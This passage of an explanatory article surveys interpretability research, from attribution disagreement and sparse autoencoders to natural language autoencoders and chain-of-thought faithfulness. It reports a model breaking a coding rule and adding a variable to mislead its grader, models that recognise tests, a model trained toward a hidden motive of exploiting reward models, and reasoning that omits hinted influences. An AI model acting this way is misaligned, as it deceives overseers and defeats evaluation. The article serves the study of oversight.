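| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with a settled person on a higher income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, compared with a settled person on a low income | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with a recent mover on a higher income | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Names this one | Or this one |

### How often the methods disagree

Real models produce the same confusion. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

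Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and described each person with just seven inputs. For a network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed when they scored whole patches of a picture, but the pixel rankings from two of the gradient methods were almost unrelated.

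The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But people read them all as answers to "what mattered?" and have no agreed way to choose between them. In 86% of the responses to an online study by the same team, data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know how to settle a conflict.

Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanations disagree. Two explanations may therefore match because a developer trained the network to make them match.

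### What the scores cannot tell an applicant

An applicant who sees a high positive score for income may assume that more income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can fail completely for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference in the model's output from the reference, and if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect.

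An input's attribution does not show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose two lenders' models use income as their only input. Each gives an applicant on $40,000 an approval score of 0.6 and the reference group an average of 0.4, so income receives the whole difference of 0.2 in both cases. Yet with further income, one model's approval score might rise while the other's falls.

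The theorem extends this to models with many inputs if that type of model can take a wide enough range of shapes, which ordinary neural networks can. Whatever a model does near the applicant, its curve can bend elsewhere to produce any attribution. Suppose a rule uses the scores to tell whether more income helps, and is guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time for models where more income helps. For models where it doesn't, the rule can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time, so its guarantees are no better than those of a coin weighted to land on "helps" 70% of the time.

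This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with how the output changed when they raised or lowered each input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which consider only inputs close to the applicant's, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

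They recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether more income would help, one can submit the same record with a higher income. A thorough search takes many queries. In one of their calculations, it took roughly 20,000 queries to detect with over 90% reliability whether ten pixels of a watermark affected a well-behaved model. The model's owner can easily run that many, but an applicant who gets one decision may have no way to do so.

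In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of how much a model relies on each input overall. They give a machine-checked proof that if two inputs are correlated, no ranking that places every input above or below every other can both reflect the individual model and stay the same after retraining. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second, with equally good results. A ranking that reflects each model must then order the two inputs differently after retraining.

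Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose data include income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender trains its model 20 times, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The main reason in the lender's refusal notice could also change from run to run. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable.

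A ranking can still explain an applicant's refusal, because it can correctly describe the particular model that refused them. But another run of the same program would have produced a different reason, so this finding undermines the idea that the reason given reflects a fact about lending.

Barez and colleagues (2026) still consider attribution useful for debugging and first audits, where a misleading score wastes some of a developer's time, but not enough when somebody needs to know how the model reached its output.

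### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer looking for a fault has every reason to pick the most revealing explanation, but a bank expecting a complaint does not. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the usefulness of such methods depends on this difference in incentives. In their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision against which to check the provider's explanation. A provider whose interests conflict with those of the person affected can therefore choose the most convenient explanation without lying.

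The two-fact lender could easily do this. If recent movers in its area are mostly immigrants, a score of 1 for the move might lead to a discrimination claim. The lender can instead compare the applicant with other recent movers, and SHAP will then assign the whole refusal to income. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a made-up population of two groups. Changing the reference from one group to the whole population shifts almost the entire attribution from one input to another.

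They point out that a provider can also choose the explanation method, its settings, such as how LIME defines nearness, and which counterfactual to present. On a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual.

The provider can also choose among models. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) performed about equally well and made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could give different explanations of the same prediction for the two models. This is partly because many explanation methods test the model on imaginary people unlike any in the data. A provider can change the model's outputs for these imaginary people without changing the decision for any real person.

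A regulator could narrow the lender's choice by prescribing, for example, SHAP with a fixed reference group. The lender could then no longer shift the blame from one input to another by changing the reference group. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify one such standard over the alternatives, but a standard need not be uniquely correct to stop a provider from picking whichever method suits it. Their point about the model is harder to answer, because even with a fixed explanation method, the lender could still choose between two equally accurate models.

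They also argue that checking an explanation makes it redundant, because an examiner has to query the model to verify it and could use the same access to test directly for discrimination. This argument is convincing for an examiner but weaker for an applicant, who will never have such access and may want to know what to change.

Bordt and colleagues treat the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it as one party, reasoning that their interests usually align. On a platform, the two are separate. For example, a bank may receive a score with three reasons attached and pass those reasons on in good faith, although the platform chose the method, the settings and the reference group. Unless the bank can see these choices, it can check the reasons little better than the applicant can.

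### Rudin's alternative

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read from the start. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable model with the same outputs, so a lender could use it and discard the original. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong for some people. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, an applicant can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

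Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are already meaningful, as age and income are, the difference is often small or absent. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS did. In Bordt and colleagues' diabetes experiment, the linear model also performed about as well as the forest. The argument seems strong for a lender with a few dozen well-defined inputs. Such a lender should at least try a points card like the one with four lines and show how much accuracy it would lose.

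The case is harder to make for images and text. One pixel means nothing by itself, so a card with points for each pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable. A common compromise is the concept bottleneck model. One part of the network turns an image into named concepts, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur", and a simple second part decides from those alone. Barez and colleagues report that such models lose accuracy when the chosen list leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the lost accuracy by passing extra information along with the named concepts, so part of the decision again rests on something nobody can read. Even in the original version, a person can follow how the concepts lead to the decision but not how the network found the concepts in the image.

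Other researchers restrict the network's structure instead, for example by training it with most of its weights set to zero, so that each unit has few connections and is easier to study. This also reduces accuracy. Barez and colleagues say that a larger network can make up the loss, but a company would have to pay for the extra size. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that commercial pressure routinely overrides the case for readable models, and cites Tesla, which uses opaque networks for driving instead of a system of separate modules or rules.

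Readable models might also leave a dishonest provider less room to choose among explanations, because the model itself serves as the explanation. Bordt and colleagues expected this but knew of no research that had tested it. The provider would still choose which readable model to build, and an applicant could read it only if the provider published it.

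## Reading the computation inside the network

An attribution measures how strongly an input, such as income or a pixel, affected an output, but not what the network computed in between. Researchers who have the weights can look for those intermediate steps. Most of their methods start by trying to separate the network's features, because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

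### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list.

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The W and b terms are the autoencoder's own weights and constants, and φ sets negative or small values to zero. Training brings ĥ as close as possible to h, while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. Without the penalty, the encoder could spread each concept over thousands of features, making them as hard to read as the original units.

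The readings in the pentagon of five features came from an encoder of this kind, which took a dot product, subtracted 0.309 and set negative results to zero. A matching decoder would multiply each reading by 1.447, which scales 0.691 back up to 1, then multiply each feature's direction by its scaled reading and add the results. For a text that is only French, this rebuilds the activations exactly. For a French text about tax, the only nonzero reading is 0.309 for dogs, so the decoder produces 0.447 in the direction for dogs, where the true activations are 0.618. Measured by squared error, the autoencoder has recovered 92% of the activations even though the label is completely wrong, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the right ones.

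Autoencoders for trained networks are much larger. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies one that expands the 768 activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into 24,576 possible features. About 74 were active at a time on the paper's test sentences. The features have no names, so another language model usually labels each one from the texts that activate it, with a phrase such as "mold growth and health implications".

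### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not how the network computes the next one. After a language model's attention heads have moved information between words, blocks of ordinary units, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process each position separately. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP does to its input:

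W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

If the match is close, a few labelled features can stand in for thousands of mixed units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

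The term a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ.

Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders gives a replacement model. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original for 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues left out those where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, 50% is low for a model meant to explain the original, and small errors at one layer can grow at the next.

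To study a single prompt, researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They measure how far each transcoder's output is from the real MLP's output and add the difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models use the same steps. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, researchers can see what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

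Once these values are fixed, the features affect one another by simple addition. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. An attribution graph draws the features as points and these contributions as arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. With the usual settings it keeps about a tenth of the points and about 80% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of points often remain, and researchers group related ones by hand.

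### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. The model correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state.

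The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital city. Together these promoted "Austin". In the shortcut, some arrows ran directly from Dallas to Austin, but a memorised link alone did not fit the graph.

This graph described the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features, the model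 answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence in this example because it changed the real model's activations and produced the answer that the two-step account predicts. Labels can be wrong, and arrows can be artefacts of the replacement model. Some of the other results that agree with the account are less informative. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure guarantees certain effects on features in earlier layers, so they put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

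They also report that the method gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases, the account covers only a small fraction of what the model did.

### When an intervention test picks the wrong circuit

Interventions can mislead too, particularly when researchers use them to choose between possible circuits. The standard test keeps the circuit's connections intact, replaces the signals on all the others, often with activations from a different prompt, and checks whether the output stays close to the original model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by four search programs for four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the program, the circuit that scored better on the standard test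 matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

Part of the problem is that the replaced signals create conditions the circuit would not encounter in the intact network, and a circuit can score well because it handles those conditions. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

Their own test has a similar weakness, because they also measured the match on new prompts with signals from other prompts in place. Two reasonable tests disagree, so a high score on one is not enough to establish a mechanism. The Dallas experiment is less exposed to this problem because the rest of the model kept running. But suppressing a feature meant pushing it to a negative strength, which may never happen in normal use.

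### How paraphrases change the features

Someone who reviews a model by its feature labels needs the labels to be reasonably stable. If a harmful request activates features about disease, a reworded version should do so too. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five openly available models and found that rewording changed the active features a great deal.

They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with many meanings in each. They then paraphrased each sentence in three ways: replacing one word with a dictionary synonym, replacing every content word before the chosen word with a synonym, and having a language model rewrite the sentence. At the chosen word, they compared the 20 strongest features in each paraphrase with the 20 strongest in the original. Their overlap score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Identical lists score 1, and lists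 with 10 features in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

| Overlap at the worst layer | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewrite | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

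GPT-2's autoencoder did worst. Its overlap fell by 73% when one word was replaced with a synonym, leaving about eight of the original 20 features, and by 95% with a full rewrite, leaving about two.

These are worst cases. Ladner and Althoff reported the worst layer. They also had a program search the whole range of activations that the paraphrases covered for the point where the features overlapped least, rather than just comparing the features of two sentences. That point may not correspond to any real sentence, so an ordinary paraphrase may change the features less.

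In one of their examples, a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. The search for the worst case found a point, within the range that one-synonym paraphrases covered, where none of the four ranked in the top eight. A filter that looked for those features would have missed the request.

The features might also have changed because the model's own processing changed. Ladner and Althoff report that the model predicted a different next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, and they expect stable features only from a stable model. They retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to stay close to the model across the whole range of paraphrases, which lowered the upper bound on its error by about 90%. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that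 the feature would survive throughout that range. They attribute this at least partly to GPT-2 itself.

It is therefore unclear how much of the instability comes from the autoencoders. Either way, the absence of a biological feature gives a reviewer only weak evidence that a request is unrelated to biology. Ladner and Althoff also cite two findings about the autoencoders themselves. Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and autoencoders trained on networks with random weights get similar interpretability scores to those trained on real ones. The second finding is similar to the one about saliency maps, which still looked convincing after the weights were randomised.

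### Dividing the weights into parts

A transcoder is a different network from the one it imitates, so it may reach the same output by another route. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, write each grid of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. The method keeps a remainder for whatever the parts don't capture, so the parts and the remainder always add up to the original weights.

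In the example of the two units that tracked French and law, French added 0.7 to both units, while law subtracted 0.7 from unit 1 and added 0.7 to unit 2. Suppose the next layer's unit 1 receives 1.4 times the old unit 2, and its unit 2 receives 1.4 times the old unit 1. These weights appear to only swap the units, but they are also the sum of two more meaningful parts.

| | Reads | Adds to new unit 1 | Adds to new unit 2 |
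|---|---|---|---|
| French part | 0.7 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2 | The result | The result |
| Law part | −0.7 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2 | The result | Minus the result |

For a French text that has nothing to do with law, both units are at 0.7 and the law part is zero, so we could delete the law part without changing anything. We could also divide the weights into the two swaps, but then the same text would need both parts. The method selects divisions in which each text needs as few parts as possible, so it would select the division into French and law.

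To find such divisions in a real model, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate how important each part is at each token. A program then removes the parts estimated to be unimportant in many combinations, including some chosen to damage the output as much as possible. Training adjusts the parts until the output is preserved despite these removals. The damaging combinations expose parts that cancel each other out, like the identical pairs in the six-part network.

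Dividing the language model's 67 million weights left about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The division was far from complete. With only the important parts in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. It also broke down when the program searched longer for damaging combinations.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a part of the model that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output so that the model became much more likely to complete them as surprised faces. Conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately picked an easy case.

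Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone, including their own graphs, because an arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another but not the rule that connects them. In the example of the lender that refuses people who have both a low income and a recent move, one model might multiply the two facts and another might add them. When both facts are present, both models have a gradient of 1 for each fact, so their graphs for that applicant would have identical arrows. For an applicant with only one of the facts, the multiplying model would output 0 and the adding model would output 1.

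A small graph can also leave out much of the computation. For a prompt that required the model to close an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly. The graph failed completely once the program could restore other parts of the model in the most damaging combination. The graph that passed this test was far more complex.

### Turning activations into sentences

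All the methods described so far leave researchers with thousands of features or parts to label and connect. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these autoencoders at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activations.

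Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the version recreated from the text, and h̄ is the average over many texts. A score of 0 means the recreation is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect match. Initial training of both copies on summaries written by another Claude model gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

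This score doesn't measure whether a description is true. The two copies could even develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and changing the order of their points. These changes made the match only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

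They also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affected the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, fed both versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model ended its next line with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, although imperfectly.

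### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in invented situations and use the results to predict behaviour in real ones. These predictions are less reliable if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Sometimes a model's written output includes a remark that the situation looks like a test, but the model might represent this internally without writing it down.

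Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations referred to an evaluation.

| Setting | Conversations with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions during coding, such as deleting files | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who had allowed this use | Under 1% |

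In the test for destructive actions, the model never mentioned its suspicion in writing.

These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation, had another model grade the descriptions, and counted the conversation if even one description referred to an evaluation. A result of 26% means that 26% of conversations had at least one such description, not that the model assigned a 26% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the counting rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

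The comparisons support the method. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the method can miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

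This means that a developer can't rule out test awareness just because the model's written output doesn't mention it. It doesn't establish that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

### An auditing game

To test whether the descriptions help with an investigation, Anthropic gave an AI agent a model whose hidden motive the researchers already knew. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The agent succeeded if it found the single motive behind these habits.

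Agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had created the motive. Agents that lacked the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In successful runs, the agent typically triggered one of the habits and found descriptions that linked that habit to known flaws in reward models.

The improvement is large, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed, even though there was certainly something to find in this game. Success also depended on which layer the researchers chose. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance where to look.

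### Invented details

The descriptions are often wrong about details. For the couplet, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Anyone can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but they cannot check a claim about what the model was representing or planning in the same way.

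The verbalizer is also a large language model, so its own computation is just as hard to read. It may describe something plausible that the activations do not contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to invent things, because its encoder is a single layer of simple arithmetic, but its features must be interpreted and may not include the relevant concept. In the auditing game, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

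### What a safety review can use

These methods are currently most useful for finding leads that a reviewer can confirm in some other way. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to review Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word of the answer, so researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

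Another lead concerned a coding task in which Mythos Preview was not allowed to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model's written output never mentioned this intention. A reviewer could have spotted the false declaration in the code, but the descriptions gave a reason to think it was deliberate.

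A review that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problems when using their method would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because the method would probably have missed some. The auditing game suggests the same. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

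Time and computation also limit a review. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt, and more time to test it. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reviewers therefore have to sample, and may miss the passage that matters. AI agents could take over much of this work, but they would still need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible.

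All of these methods require white-box access. Autoencoders and transcoders learn from a model's activations, interventions change those activations, parameter decomposition divides the weights, and a natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the whole model. A bank that only receives scores from a platform can't use any of them. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models. They can't repeat the measurements on Claude without access to its activations.

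## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who knows the language can follow it without training an autoencoder or labelling thousands of features. If a lender's model wrote three paragraphs about an applicant's debts and then refused the loan, those paragraphs would seem to explain the refusal.

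The reasoning a language model writes out plays a part in its computation, because the model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of successive steps, but a model can solve problems that need more by writing down intermediate results, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

A model's activations contain far more information than the text it writes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found active features for Texas, although the model had written nothing about Texas. A postcode or a user's passing remark could also affect an answer without appearing in the model's written reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers does not particularly encourage a model to list everything that led to them, and the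 human writing it learned from is full of arguments for every kind of conclusion.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its activations and treat its written chain of thought as a partial report. Some of the evidence comes from tasks on which a model keeps much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces the words, which suggests that the extra computation matters more than their meaning. Researchers can also predict from the activations whether an answer will be right before the model writes out the relevant reasoning. Wang makes an exception for systems in which the answer has to depend on the written steps, such as those in which the model writes a program that a separate computer runs.

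### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for one kind of omission in a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer stays at B or moves to D, they set the case aside. If it moves to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

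Faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the hint and whose reasoning acknowledges it) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints were written statements, which moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this difference, since two models of the same size, 32 billion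 weights, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

| Hint | Answers that moved | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
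| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Some of these answers may have moved by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. The sixth hint gives a rough idea of how many. It added no text and only put the target answer first in the list, and 186 answers, or 3% of the runs, moved to the target. The claim about an earlier conversation moved only 11%. If 3% would have moved anyway, more than a quarter of the cases in the table's first row had nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that omitted it was accurate. The correction would be small for the unauthorised answer, which moved over half of all answers.

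The experiment may also make models look more open about their reasoning than they are in ordinary use. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which tend to conflict with the model's own reasoning. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Most influences on a real decision are probably also less conspicuous than a hint that supplies the answer.

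A lender could adapt the test by submitting the same application with two different postcodes. If the decision changes but the only reason given both times is a missed payment, the model's account is incomplete, even though the missed payment is real.

### The rate depends on the judge

The last two columns of the table describe the same answers. For the first, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. For the second, a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models voted on the cases without a match. The overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second.

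The professor hint shows why the program and a judge can differ. Suppose a model's reasoning reads "The professor says C, but I should check this myself" and then reaches C through a chemistry argument. The program counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the professor. A judge who asks whether the argument relied on the professor may say no. The choice of method affects the models' rankings as well as the averages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models according to Claude and first according to the program.

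The better method depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention is enough to alert someone looking for outside influence. But for an applicant who wants the reason for a decision, a mention followed by a false claim that the influence didn't affect the decision could be more misleading than no mention at all.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the 2025 one, but this doesn't mean that the model became more likely to acknowledge hints. Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. Reports of a faithfulness rate should include the wording of the hints and name the judge.

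Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, found that a classifier using a model's activations identified unfaithful reasoning considerably more accurately than a language model that read only the text. However, the classifier needs access to the model's internals.

### What reaches the answer

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then an answer. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

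A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), applied the same search to 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the hinted answer.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The method probably exaggerates the difference. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words and an answer may have a few dozen, so the reasoning has many more chances to contain a keyword. Some keywords, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can also appear without any reference to a hint. Still, accidental matches would have to be very common to produce a gap of nearly 60 points.

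Young suggests that training, rather than deliberate deception, caused the gap. A model rewarded only for its answer may learn to leave out of that answer anything that would look suspicious, while the same information remains useful in its reasoning. This hypothesis can't be tested with Young's data. Whatever the cause, a person who reads only the answer will miss most of these influences, and companies often show users little more than the answer. In about one case in eight, reading the reasoning would not have revealed the influence either.

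### When the reasoning causes the answer

A chain of thought could omit an influence and still affect the model's answer, or it could have no effect on an answer the model would have given anyway. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish these cases by altering the text. They took a question that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, changed one step (replacing a 2 with a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the new answer is wrong, the model has usually followed the altered step. If the answer is still right, the model has either ignored the error or corrected it.

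| Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google | Correct before any tampering | Wrong answer after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

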